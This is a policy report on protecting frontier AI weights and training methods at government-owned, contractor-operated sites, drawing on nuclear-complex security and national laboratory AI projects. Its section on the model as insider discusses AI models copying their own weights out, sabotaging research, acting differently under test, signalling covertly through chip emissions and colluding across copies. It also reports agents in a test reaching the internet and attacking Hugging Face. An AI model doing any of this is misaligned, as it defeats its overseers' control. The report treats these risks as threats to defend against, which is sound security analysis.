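Developers can restrict access to the files that hold model weights, but the techniques used to create those weights are harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and cataloged 44 ways to steal these techniques. The experts worried most about people, including employees who reveal something in a conference talk or a casual conversation. The most valuable techniques are not necessarily the hardest to steal.

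Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so years of improvements add up to a very large reduction.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for these insights, which add to the measures for weights:

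- Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good practice, such as encrypting disks and sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it.
- Level 3 brings formal compartments, meaning groups of secrets with separate access lists, along with monitoring of employees' behavior and a ban on personal devices for research.
- Level 4 adds shielded and soundproofed workspaces, limits on foreign travel and rules for reporting relationships. Researchers may work remotely only from approved locations.
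- Level 5 ends remote work on these insights altogether. Researchers need a clearance or something equivalent, may have to live on site, and cannot work in more than one of the most secret compartments.

Much of the last level resembles security at Los Alamos in 1944. Compartmentalization may harm research the most, since AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Los Alamos had the same difficulty. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where scientists discussed problems from across the project, because he thought they would solve them faster that way. This openness also helped Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union.

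The experts were split over how much of this is worthwhile. Some from ordinary cybersecurity questioned the need for soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential against a hostile state. The two groups largely agreed that the strictest measures would greatly reduce productivity, but disagreed about whether protecting a company's secrets justified the loss. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that compartments as strict as those typical of US government programs would slow AI companies down too much.

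Someone who leaves a weapons laboratory still can't lawfully reveal Restricted Data, but federal law has no such category for AI training methods. A researcher who quits an AI developer remains bound by a confidentiality agreement, but can take years of experience to a competitor. Putting the computers in a government building would not change this. Congress would have to create new secrecy rules covering offices, universities and rival companies as well as the cluster.

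### A plant that changes every day

Pantex mostly works on warhead designs that are decades old. Its managers can study a procedure for months before changing it, and inspectors can review each change. Researchers at an AI developer constantly rewrite their training code, and often have to run it to learn what they need. Checking every change carefully slows their work, but without careful checks an attacker can hide a malicious change among thousands of harmless ones.

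The SL5 draft sets different rules for different parts of the air-gapped network. Code that touches the weights must be tested and signed, while researchers can experiment more freely elsewhere. That seems sensible, but it adds a checkpoint to the most competitive part of the work, because every promising experiment has to move into an enclave before it can improve the main model. RAND avoids this problem in its inference center by keeping the software fixed, which a training cluster can't do.

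The raw materials are also harder to inspect. A nuclear plant can test uranium for impurities, but training data comes in huge quantities, much of it written by strangers, and an attacker may have corrupted some of it. Under the draft, a developer would hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes screening. Thiergart and colleagues say that today's screening methods can't reliably catch sophisticated attackers, and that protection against this threat depends on research breakthroughs.

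The weapons complex makes some of its most sensitive parts itself, including chips that Sandia produces in its own fabrication plant, but no AI developer makes all of its own chips, networking gear and power equipment. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States. An attacker who altered a chip during manufacturing could get past every defense that relies on that chip. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report warning that China makes most of the world's generators, transformers and other critical data center components, and could delay replacements after an act of sabotage. The federal government would buy from many of the same suppliers, although it could inspect equipment more thoroughly and order it earlier.

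### Training across several sites

Weapons work also spreads over several sites, but its products move in discrete shipments. Federal agents drive each finished part to the next plant under armed guard. The draft would treat weights much the same way. If a transfer between two enclaves exceeded the limit on outbound data, someone would have to carry the data on encrypted drives.

This works well for a finished model but badly for one still in training. Chips that train a model together usually have to exchange updates many times an hour, often every few seconds. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative: each site trains separately, and couriers exchange the updates once a day. They say that training across distant sites may be infeasible under their rules. They are unsure whether even two encryption devices in a row could secure a long-distance connection against a leading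 state, and they invite others to find a better solution.

Keeping everything in one place would solve the security problem but make it hard to supply enough electricity. IFP cites a projection by the Electric Power Research Institute that a single training run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030. One large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Few places could supply that much power to a single site, so developers have a strong reason to spread large training runs over several. Groves could put the Hanford reactors near the big river and plentiful power they needed, but a secure training cluster might need more electricity than any one location can offer. This problem would disappear only if the forecast were far too high.

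### When the model is the insider

Unlike plutonium, an advanced AI model might sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside servers, either because an attacker has corrupted it or because training has given it goals that its developer did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues count this as a distinct form of insider threat.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their weights stayed on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could shut them down. A model running on machines rented under someone else's name would be much harder to stop. Control of the weights therefore matters for safety as well as secrecy, and many defenses serve both purposes. An air gap, limits on outbound data and restrictions on code all make it harder to get a model out, whether a person or the model itself is trying to do it. The shielded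 racks also help, since a capable model could in principle vary a chip's radio emissions to send a hidden message.

Methods for guarding against disloyal employees transfer less easily to AI models. Investigators can check an applicant's finances and talk to former colleagues, but a new model has no history outside the laboratory. Developers can test the model, but it may behave differently in tests than in actual use. The two-person rule is also less effective if AI models fill both roles. Two employees are unlikely to be working for the same foreign power, but two copies of one model have the same training and could have the same hidden flaw. A developer would need a human, or at least a very different model, to give the second approval.

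An AI system can also weaken barriers between people without any hostile purpose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's files might reveal a secret from one compartment to a user in another. Restricting what it can read would prevent this but make the assistant less useful.

The current draft contains no measures specifically for misaligned models, though its drafters expect to address them in later versions. Thiergart argued in the 2025 talk that no system could indefinitely contain an AI far more capable than humans. Strong containment would give people time to find something better. If Thiergart is right, SL5 would be a temporary defense against the most advanced models, even if it worked well against spies.

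### Which methods carry over

Physical security methods carry over best from a weapons plant to a frontier cluster. Guards, layered fences, shielded rooms and searches at the door protect drives full of weights much as they protect nuclear material, and the SL5 draft already bases its building rules on those for the government's secure rooms. As the site's owner, the government would bring long experience with these methods and could post an armed force at the gate. The two-person rule also carries over to human staff with little change.

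Outside inspections should carry over too, but the tests would differ. At Y-12, a camera stayed broken for months while the paperwork looked good. The equivalent failure at a cluster would be a limit on outbound data that someone had raised to meet a deadline and never lowered. Inspectors could find it by trying to send out a large file, which is cheaper than staging a mock assault. They would have to repeat the test often because the software around the limit would keep changing.

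Security clearances would only partly suit a frontier cluster. The government can check backgrounds better than a company can, but weapons laboratories can recruit mostly American citizens and wait for the results. AI developers would have to replace some of their best people unless the government created a faster process that accepted more foreigners and the risk that comes with them.

Material accounting can reveal theft from a weapons plant, but it would not reveal the theft of a model, because copying leaves the original in place. A weapons plant can also settle on a design and then guard a stable process. That approach does not suit a training cluster, which exists to produce something its developer has not built before. The developer has to let in new code and data every day and may need several sites to work as one. The weapons plant is therefore a better guide to storing and running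 a finished model than to training a new one.

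## How close do AI systems at the national laboratories already come to the model?

Since 2025, researchers at Los Alamos have run OpenAI's models on a supercomputer that the government owns and a contractor operates. Nvidia, Oracle, AMD and Amazon have also made deals with the Department of Energy, and one laboratory wants its own AI data center. As of December 2026, none of these projects trains a frontier model from scratch at a GOCO site, but they show how the department has divided ownership, daily control and security in projects with AI companies, and who holds the model weights.

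### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

OpenAI announced its deal with the government in January 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft would install a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, on the Los Alamos supercomputer Venado. Researchers at Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, could also use it. Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, then the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world, was running OpenAI's o3.

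Most of this arrangement is ordinary GOCO practice. The government owns Venado and its building, and Triad, the laboratory's operator, runs both under NNSA's security rules. OpenAI is a supplier, but it is unusual for a supplier to provide model weights. NNSA (2025) described the models as running on Venado's own Nvidia chips, so a working copy of the weights must be inside the classified network.

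This arrangement is a real concession by OpenAI, which presumably kept its legal rights to the model but can hardly monitor classified queries from its own offices or switch the model off remotely, as it can with commercial customers. The contract would determine whether laboratory staff can copy the model file and what happens to it when the deal ends.

The classified network protects the laboratory's secrets much better than it protects OpenAI's model weights. A physicist who asks o3 about a warhead puts nuclear secrets into the question, and those secrets stay behind the laboratory's defenses. But OpenAI also served o3 to the public from ordinary data centers, so a thief could try to steal the weights from one of those instead.

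Venado comes close to RAND's design for a secure facility for finished models, but only in protecting the government's secrets. To protect the weights as well, the developer would have to stop selling access to the model from less secure sites.

Putting commercial models in a weapons laboratory may also raise the stakes of an attack. In CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, Jacob Wentz argues that a spy seeking only a company's trade secrets could appear to be scouting nuclear systems. The United States might then retaliate far more strongly than it would over commercial theft. That prospect could deter some attackers, but it could also turn a misunderstanding into a crisis. A new site away from the weapons laboratories would largely avoid this risk.

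Los Alamos will soon have more computing power. NNSA (2026) has announced plans for two more supercomputers there, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) will build with Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### A cloud for nuclear secrets

On June 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced a cloud service, set up with Amazon Web Services, for Secret/Restricted Data, meaning nuclear weapons information classified at the Secret level. According to NNSA (2026), it is the first cloud with enterprise authorization to process such data. The service lets weapons designers and production staff at the agency's laboratories and plants across the country use the same tools for engineering, simulation and data analysis.

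NNSA decides whether the service is safe enough for its secrets, and Amazon supplies the technology. The agency did not say in its announcement who owns the servers or where they are. If the government owns them and keeps them at NNSA sites, the cloud is a new kind of equipment inside the existing GOCO system. If Amazon owns them and keeps them in its own buildings, the department has accepted contractor-owned facilities for some of the secrets it has guarded most closely since 1946. That would weaken the argument that secrets this important need a government-owned building.

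The law on Restricted Data covers the information in either case, so Amazon's employees would need clearances to see it. A developer that copied the arrangement to protect its weights would get the technical controls and accreditation, but not the criminal penalties.

### The Genesis Mission

The cloud will also host NNSA's first work under the Genesis Mission, a program that President Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025. The Department of Energy leads the program, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). It funds research projects, including 297 in the first year (Department of Energy 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*), and is supposed to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, data and instruments in a single platform. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter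 Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt 2026) reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments by July 2026 and a consortium of more than 340 companies, universities and laboratories. Genesis ties together several projects that began separately, including new machines at Oak Ridge and an AI data center that the Pacific Northwest laboratory is considering. It is a science program, and protecting frontier weights from foreign states is not its main purpose.

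### AMD's share of Lux

Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is the first supercomputer to go into service for Genesis. It has more than 4,000 AI chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. In November 2026 it entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place.

The Department of Energy paid for Lux under an unusual model, described in *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025), in which the government and a company both invest in a machine and then share its computing power. The announcement gives a total of more than $1 billion for Lux and a second machine, Discovery, but not each partner's contribution.

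The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, the laboratory's supercomputing center, operates Lux on the department's behalf. Half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to Genesis. A node-hour is one hour of computing on a node, a unit of eight AI chips. The other half is for paid use. AMD will use some of that time for development and testing, and will offer some to other companies and public bodies. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to keep about 320 chips running continuously.

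DuPont's plant at Hanford had a single customer, whereas Lux will run jobs for private companies alongside the government's. The laboratory decides how the machine works and what security rules apply, and companies buy time on it. This is some evidence that a GOCO cluster could serve a commercial developer. But AMD, a chipmaker, gains from Lux if scientists learn to use its products, while a frontier developer would want nearly the whole machine for months and would care a great deal about who else could access its weights.

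The department said that co-investment would cut the time needed to set up a supercomputer from years to months. In October 2025 it promised Lux for early 2026. In July, AMD said the machine was still under construction, with funded projects due to start in October. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported on November 20 that it was live, about 13 months after the announcement. Discovery, which the department is buying in the traditional way, should arrive in 2028. This comparison somewhat overstates how much time the partnership saves, because Lux uses chips AMD was already selling in 2025, while Discovery has to wait for a later generation.

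Security on Lux is much lighter than on Venado. Lux uses the department's "Moderate" controls, as does Frontier, Oak Ridge's main research supercomputer. In the federal system, "moderate" applies where a breach would do serious harm, and "high" where the harm would be severe or catastrophic. Users may bring export-controlled data to Lux, and the computing center plans further controls that would also allow health records and certain military technical data.

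These labels do not translate directly into RAND's security levels, but a shared research machine that invites outside companies to buy time is much less isolated than the air-gapped network in the SL5 draft. Wentz also warns that, although classified weapons systems stay on closed networks, the research systems and shared clouds around them are often less restricted, and each new partner can give an attacker another way in.

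Los Alamos and Oak Ridge belong to the same department and have the same kind of contract, but their machines have different security because the department expects them to hold different information. Moving a frontier model to a GOCO site would therefore not be enough to protect it. Officials would first have to decide that its weights deserve the same protection as weapons data, and then pay for that protection.

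### The plans for Argonne

The machines planned for Argonne would be much larger. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. Oracle would also give the department's researchers immediate access to Oracle's own AI computing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* gives Solstice's power as 200 megawatts.

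Government and industry are again supposed to share the investment and the computing power. Verdict reported that both machines would be on Argonne's government-owned campus. The department has been less clear about who will own the chips. Its announcement gave no price, no delivery date for Solstice, and no explanation of how the partners would divide the computing time or the security work. If Oracle owned the racks and ran them as part of its cloud, the cluster would not be GOCO even though it sat on a GOCO site.

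Argonne expected Equinox to be working in the first half of 2026, and *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (Marshall, 2025) gave the same timeline. In November, Amir described Lux as the first Genesis supercomputer to go live, which suggests that Equinox was late.

Of these projects, Solstice would come closest to a frontier cluster at a GOCO site. The department has said that researchers will use the two machines to train "new frontier models" for open science. Researchers who do open science usually publish their results and may well publish the weights too, in which case nobody would need to steal them. The department could still learn how to run 100,000 chips at once, but it would gain little experience in keeping a model secret.

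### Pacific Northwest's own data center

Battelle, which operates Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State, has considered a simpler arrangement. In February 2026 it asked companies for information about building an AI data center at the laboratory that could train and run large language models for science and government. BeBeez's *Pacific Northwest National Lab considers building AI data center* (2026) reports that the department would fund and operate the center. In practice Battelle would presumably run it, as it runs the rest of the laboratory.

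This would be a GOCO facility in the full sense, and models trained there for government work would probably stay under the laboratory's control. No company would need to invest in return for computing time.

The center would also be tiny, starting at about 2 megawatts in 2028 and might later grow to about 40. Solstice's figures work out at 2 kilowatts per chip, so 2 megawatts would supply roughly 1,000 chips. The plan is at an early stage. FedScoop's *National labs work to optimize AI infrastructure amid Genesis Mission* reports that the laboratory wanted the answers to help it work out technical requirements and a purchasing strategy.

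### Where the state owns only the ground

Private companies, rather than the laboratories, are developing the largest AI projects on the department's land. In July 2026 the department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a $100 billion data center complex at Paducah, Kentucky, a government-owned site where uranium enrichment has ended, according to *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026). The same month, NNSA picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for an AI data center at the Savannah River Site, with 2 gigawatts of its own generating capacity, as World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reported. The department had also asked for private proposals at Oak Ridge, but Pounds reported in August, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, that it was not accepting them.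 At sites like these the government supplies the land, while private investors pay for the computers and decide who uses them. An AI developer that rents the computers would hold its own model weights, and the department's say over their security would depend on the lease, as at the Ohio campus that OpenAI hoped to rent.

### The cases side by side

| Project | Who owns the machine | Who operates it | Who holds the weights | Who secures it | Published size |
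|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado, Los Alamos | Government | Triad, for NNSA | A copy of OpenAI's model is on the machine; OpenAI has others | The laboratory, on a classified network | 19th-fastest supercomputer in August 2025 |
| NNSA's secret-level cloud | Not specified | Amazon and NNSA; exact split not specified | No frontier model announced | NNSA authorizes it; Amazon supplies the technology | Not specified |
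| Lux, Oak Ridge | Department and AMD both invested; title not specified | The laboratory | Probably each user, for its own models | The laboratory, at the "Moderate" level | More than 4,000 chips |
| Equinox and Solstice, Argonne (planned) | Shared investment; title not specified | Not specified in detail | Researchers, who may publish them | Not specified | 10,000 and 100,000 chips; 200 MW for Solstice |
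| Pacific Northwest data center (under study) | Government | Battelle, presumably | The laboratory, presumably | The laboratory, presumably | About 2 MW, later perhaps 40 MW |
| Paducah and Savannah River (planned) | Private investors | Private companies | The developer that rents the machines | The companies, unless the lease adds government duties | 2 GW of generating capacity at Savannah River |

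AI companies appear in this table as suppliers, investors, customers and possible tenants, but none operates a national laboratory. The contractors that do, such as Triad and Battelle, know how to run government research sites but have never built a leading commercial AI model. By contrast, the government hired DuPont and Tennessee Eastman to run its wartime plants because they already had the industrial skills it needed.

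### Could the laboratories train a frontier model?

Solstice and Lux are much smaller than the largest AI data centers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, that the largest one operating, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Solstice would have about a fifth of that. Lux, at 2 kilowatts per chip, would need around 8 megawatts, less than a hundredth of Colossus 2's power.

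Size alone does not quite rule out a frontier training run, however. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a convenient threshold to use here. Each of Lux's chips can perform up to 5 × 10^15 operations a second at the low precision that developers often use for training. If the chips averaged a third of that rate, a year of Lux's node-hours would provide about 1.7 × 10^26 operations. A training run would reach 10^26 in about seven months if Lux did nothing else, and in a little over 14 months if a developer bought every hour for sale.

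No developer competing with others would wait that long. But Solstice would have about 30 times as many chips as Lux has in use on average, and the chips are broadly similar in speed, so it could do the same work in roughly a week. The government would then have a machine on one of its GOCO sites large enough to train a model of that size. It would still be much smaller than the biggest private clusters, which also have to run the many experiments that come before a final training run.

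A frontier model needs data, training methods and skilled staff as well as hardware. The laboratories have scientific data that developers lack, and staff who are very good at running supercomputers. They mostly lack the developers' unpublished training methods and the teams that spend years improving them. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, lists an approach for training science and engineering models with up to a trillion parameters (weights). A model that large could be very useful in chemistry or fusion research, but its size would not make it a frontier model if its data and training methods were weaker.

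The same team also plans to host frontier-scale models for the laboratories' researchers. For now, the department seems to expect companies to keep training the most capable general models, and its laboratories to run them and build more specialized ones.

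## How could ownership, security and control be divided at a frontier cluster?

None of the Department of Energy's current projects would give a developer an SL5 site for training its best models. In 2025, Nevo proposed a three-stage program that would end with building such sites. The Departments of Defense and Energy and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, would start with a feasibility study. They would look for existing buildings worth converting, draw up construction requirements and work out what legal authority the government needs. Either Defense or Energy would then fund small pilot centers that could run finished models but not train large ones from scratch. If the pilots worked, government and industry would build full-scale SL5 facilities together.

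The government would own these facilities, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the national laboratories. The Defense Department would handle physical security, and the intelligence agencies would handle counterintelligence. Nevo expects construction to cost tens of billions of dollars, but presents the program mainly as a way to keep options open. The United States would develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to require developers to use them, reward them for doing so, or leave the choice to them.

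The pilot centers would do sensitive work for government agencies. They would also be available in an emergency, if a developer found after training a model that it needed far better protection than the company could provide. IFP took up this idea in August 2026. It wants the military, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centers such as RAND to build a prototype SL4 or SL5 cluster for government use, to which companies could transfer their weights "if the situation demands it". AI companies, chipmakers or cloud providers could contribute the hardware for the pilot. Government and industry could also test new models there, with less risk that a model would get out as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

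More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government in a letter to prepare to slow automated AI research if necessary. In response, IFP looked for measures that would cost little, or be useful anyway, if the feared acceleration never came. A small secure cluster fits that description fairly well, because agencies have secrets to process either way. A complex costing tens of billions of dollars would be much harder to justify on those grounds.

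Joint public and private investment in AI security has wider support. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked it sixth in importance among possible measures. But joint investment could mean a shared testing program as easily as a government-owned data center, so the ranking is weak evidence for state ownership.

Nevo's comparison with the national laboratories leaves open whose models the operator would train and who would own the weights. Depending on the answers, the facility could be a mission cluster, which trains models for the government; a hosted cluster, where a developer trains its own models under government security; or a weight refuge, which takes in models a developer has already trained.

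### The mission cluster

In a mission cluster, federal officials decide what to train and the government keeps the result. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar et al., 2024) argues that the United States and its allies may have to train models specifically for their capacity to do terrible harm, to learn what an enemy could do with AI. This work would suit a mission cluster. Some of it would use classified data, companies have little commercial reason to do it, and the weights would be far too dangerous for an ordinary server.

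Suppose the government wants a model that can attack the control systems of power plants, so that defenders can study its methods. A program office would order the work under an existing contract, as program offices do at the national laboratories. The operator would assemble the data, train the model and test it inside the cluster. Government officials would then decide who could use it.

A laboratory contractor could run the cluster with its cleared staff, but would have to learn how to train a frontier model. A developer already knows how, but might have to create a separate subsidiary for the work, which Zelikow and colleagues expect to be costly and to complicate the company's management.

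A building for a frontier cluster would not be new for a GOCO site. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Government Computing Facility* outlines plans for a classified computing building of about 329,000 square feet, with two data halls. Developers have also shown interest. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), OpenAI urged the White House in October 2025 to create infrastructure on which the government could run frontier AI without the big cloud companies' constraints.

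The same paper argues that if the government had controlled the weights, its later conflict with Anthropic over terms of use would not have arisen. That is probably right for a model the government trains itself. If the government started from a developer's model, the developer could still write limits on use into the license.

A mission cluster would do little to protect the weights that foreign states most want to steal, because developers would keep training their main models in their own data centers.

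### The hosted cluster

A hosted cluster would protect a developer's main models during training. The government would own the plant, post the guards and control everything that entered or left, including data. The developer would own the weights and choose what to train.

A researcher who wanted to try a new training method on the main model would first test it on a less protected part of the network, then submit the code for use in a weight enclave. The site's security staff would check that authorized people had approved the code and that it had passed the required tests, but would not judge whether the idea was good. Even so, a security office that took a week over each change would in effect control the pace of research, so the contract would have to set deadlines for these checks and give the developer a way to appeal.

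As with OpenAI's model at Los Alamos, a hosted cluster would do little to protect a model if the developer also kept copies in ordinary data centers to serve its customers. A hosted cluster is therefore most useful for a model that the developer has not yet released or keeps for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues drafted their standard mainly for models kept for internal research.

The data center planned for the Savannah River Site differs from a hosted cluster, where the government could replace the developer and keep the facility. HSToday's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* describes a 1-gigawatt data center with on-site power that would begin with natural gas and move to nuclear. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 4* reports that NNSA had asked for companies interested in a "long-term lease". Under such a lease, the private side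 would normally own the data center and could take its security equipment or its tenants elsewhere when the term ended.

Speed is the main argument for leasing. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*, NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, said that working with the private sector would let the agency move faster. A hosted cluster would take longer but allow more control over the building's design and security. The delay could matter a great deal if the most dangerous models are only a few years away.

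### The weight refuge

A weight refuge would receive models after training. RAND's design for a secure inference center would suit it well, because a refuge doesn't need ongoing software changes or fast links to other sites.

It could also be small. A model with 2 terabytes of weights would fit in the memory of 11 chips with 192 gigabytes each, a typical amount for recent AI chips. Serving several users would take more chips, but a few racks could keep a number of models usable for government work.

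Most preparation would have to happen before an emergency. The developer and the government would agree on who could order a transfer, and engineers would make sure the model's software ran on the refuge's chips. In an emergency, two authorized people would copy the weights to encrypted drives and take them to the refuge under guard. Staff there would confirm that the copy was complete and unaltered.

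The developer would then have to erase or secure every other copy, since otherwise the transfer would only add another place from which the model could be stolen. If the model were already on sale, the developer would have to withdraw it. The transfer therefore works best if the developer recognizes the danger before releasing the model and before a spy has stolen the weights.

IFP's phrase "if the situation demands it" could cover different situations. The intelligence agencies might learn that a foreign state was about to steal a model, or a developer might find in testing that its model could do AI research by itself. The government would have the evidence in the first case and the company in the second, so either should be able to ask for a transfer. Whether the government could insist on one is a harder legal question.

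### Dividing up the plant

The table shows one workable division for each design. For a hosted cluster, it assumes that a single contractor, separate from the developer, runs the guards, cameras and network boundary. This avoids repeating the mistake made at Y-12, where the guards depended on another company for repairs.

| Item | Mission cluster | Hosted cluster | Weight refuge |
|---|---|---|---|
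| Land and building | Government | Government | Government |
| Power | Government contract with a supplier | Government contract, with a private power plant on site if necessary | Government, with backup power |
| Chips | Government | Government, or the developer with a ban on removing chips that could still hold data | Government, partly from company contributions |
| Weights | Government, except for rights in a developer's original model | Developer | Developer owns them; government has custody |
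| Code | Operator writes it; government receives broad rights | Developer writes and owns it; site contractor checks what enters the enclaves | Fixed software; government and developer approve changes |
| Network boundary | Operator, under government rules and tests | Site contractor, under government rules and tests | Operator, under government rules and tests |
| Staff vetting | Government clearances | Developer hires; government decides who may enter | Government clearances for a small staff |
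| Incident command | Operator acts at once; field office then takes over | Site contractor acts at once; field office takes over, with the developer advising | Operator acts at once; field office then takes over |
| Shutdown | Operator or government | Either side can stop a run; both must agree to restart it | Government; developer can request it |
| Release of the model | Government | Developer, subject to general law | Developer and government together |

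Ownership of the chips matters less than it might seem, because the site would have to stop chips from leaving with traces of the model weights whoever owned them, and might have to destroy some parts instead of selling them. A developer that owned the chips could replace them on its own schedule, while a government that owned them could inspect them before installation and keep them if the developer left.

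National laboratory contracts already touch on ownership of AI models. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* allows "Model Data" produced in joint work with an outside company to be protected from publication, and the federal statute it cites allows such protection for up to five years. Another notice in the same clause permits disclosure of marked data to the Department of Energy's other sites and to nonprofit research institutions for evaluation. A developer that put its main model in a hosted cluster would surely refuse those terms. It would want a contract that gave the government no right to copy or examine the weights except in a few listed emergencies.

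Incident command needs particular care because data can leave quickly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests an emergency channel modeled on CRITIC, which sends urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

That would still be too slow on a fast, uncapped connection, because a thief could copy a whole model in under half an hour. If outbound data were capped at 3 megabytes per second, the thief would get only about 11 gigabytes in an hour, roughly half a percent of a 2-terabyte model. The person on duty should therefore be able to cut the outside link without asking anyone, and the cap would give senior officials time to make the other decisions.

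Cutting the link need not stop a training run inside the cluster. Stopping the run is more serious, because the developer loses expensive computing time and a nervous official might do it too readily. At a hosted cluster, the contract could allow the government to stop a run only for listed dangers, such as evidence that the model was trying to copy itself. Requiring both sides to agree on a restart would keep the developer from resuming too soon, but would also let the government hold up a competitor's product indefinitely. An outside panel with a short deadline could settle disputes.

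Control over a model's release does not depend on who owns the data center. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. If Conner is right, federal officials already have some influence over releases from private data centers. In a hosted cluster, the government would guard the weights and could also delay their release, so it would be wise to assign security and release decisions to different agencies.

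### Testing the designs against the contract rules

The Department of Energy's management and operating contract is the obvious legal form for a GOCO cluster. Its four traditional criteria are that the work needs a government facility, requires a close relationship with the operator, is separate from the operator's other business, and serves a continuing agency mission. The department now follows a revised text that omits these criteria, so failing one would not make a contract illegal, but it would still suggest that this type of contract was unsuitable.

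| Criterion | Mission cluster | Hosted cluster | Weight refuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government facility | Passes if private sites cannot give enough protection | Passes on the same condition | Passes on the same condition |
| Close relationship | Passes | Passes on security; the developer would resist federal control of its costs and staff | Passes |
| Separate from other business | Passes for a laboratory contractor; doubtful for a developer | Fails for the developer; passes for a site contractor | Passes for an independent operator |
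| Continuing agency mission | Passes | Fails for commercial training; protecting the site could pass if Congress made it a mission | Passes if the refuge also does regular government work |

All three designs depend on showing that a private site would be inadequate, and that may get harder to show. The Next Web (2026) reports that CoreWeave and Leidos intend to offer a classified cloud for both training and running models. If they do, the case for a federal building would have to rest on the gap between the rules for classified work and SL5, or on the government's need to keep the plant when a contractor leaves.

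A mission cluster fits existing law best. The Department of Energy could add one to a national laboratory under that laboratory's contract, though it would still need money from Congress. The Defense Department lacks authority for a management and operating contract, but it could use another kind of contract, as it does for Lincoln Laboratory. If a developer became the operator, officials would have to decide whether a subsidiary would really keep the government's work separate from the company's own.

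In a hosted cluster, the developer can't sensibly be the management and operating contractor, because its main business is training models for its own customers, not running an agency program. The older text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation also bars these contracts for functions that an agency could more properly handle by letting a company use or rent government property, which is close to what the developer would be doing.

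The government could get around this with two agreements. A site contractor would run the building, guards and network boundary under a management and operating contract, and the developer would sign a separate agreement to use the machines. The site would be a GOCO facility with the developer as its user, not its operator. Companies can already buy time on Lux, at Oak Ridge, on roughly this basis. The Department of Energy has also asked industry about leasing its land for AI data centers, including possible operating models, so it has already considered AI companies as tenants.

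Besides permitting an agency to rent out machines at a hosted cluster, Congress would have to make protecting private AI models part of the agency's mission. Otherwise, critics could fairly ask why it was spending public money on a company's product. The government would also need a legal basis for vetting people who handle company secrets rather than classified information. Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for employment-law exceptions that allow stricter screening at private sites. Finally, Congress would have to decide when officials could stop a training run and whether the government would owe the developer compensation.

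A weight refuge passes the mission test most easily if it has daily work. A vault that stood empty until an emergency would look less like a continuing program, and its staff would get little practice. Nevo and IFP both want their pilot centers to run models for the government, which would give the centers daily work.

A voluntary transfer to the refuge would need only a contract, but a compulsory one is legally doubtful. Zelikow and colleagues think the Defense Production Act gives the President considerable power over AI companies. The act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' and, in their reading, force companies to take part in defense work. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers disagree about how far such powers would go without approval from Congress or the courts.

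Making a company surrender its most valuable file and delete its own copies is not quite the same as requiring priority on its products or ordering it to perform a service. The government would probably have to pay compensation, and the company could go to court while the danger grew. If Congress wants a power to compel transfers, it should define in advance what would trigger a transfer and how long custody would last.

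### A single national project

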